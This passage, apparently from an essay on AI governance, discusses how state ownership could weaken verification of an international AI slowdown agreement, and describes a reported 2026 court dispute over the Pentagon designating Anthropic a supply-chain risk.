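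State ownership could also make verification harder for the other side. Today, a verifier can compare a developer's declarations with a cloud company's bills, and evaluators such as METR can publish at least some of what they find. In a state project, one government would control both the declarations and the bills, evaluators would need its permission to publish anything, and a whistleblower might go to prison for revealing military secrets. It would be clearer who could sign an agreement, but there would be fewer independent sources of evidence that the state was complying with it.

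A government can also restrict a developer without taking it over. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In August a California court had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

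The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about verifying a slowdown. But a developer that promises to slow down also has to keep control of its models and be willing to exercise that control. A military that depends on those models might see the promise as a threat to its supply, particularly if a Chinese company's conduct could trigger the slowdown. The US government could then block an agreement even if an American developer was sincere and had a willing Chinese partner and good verification tools.
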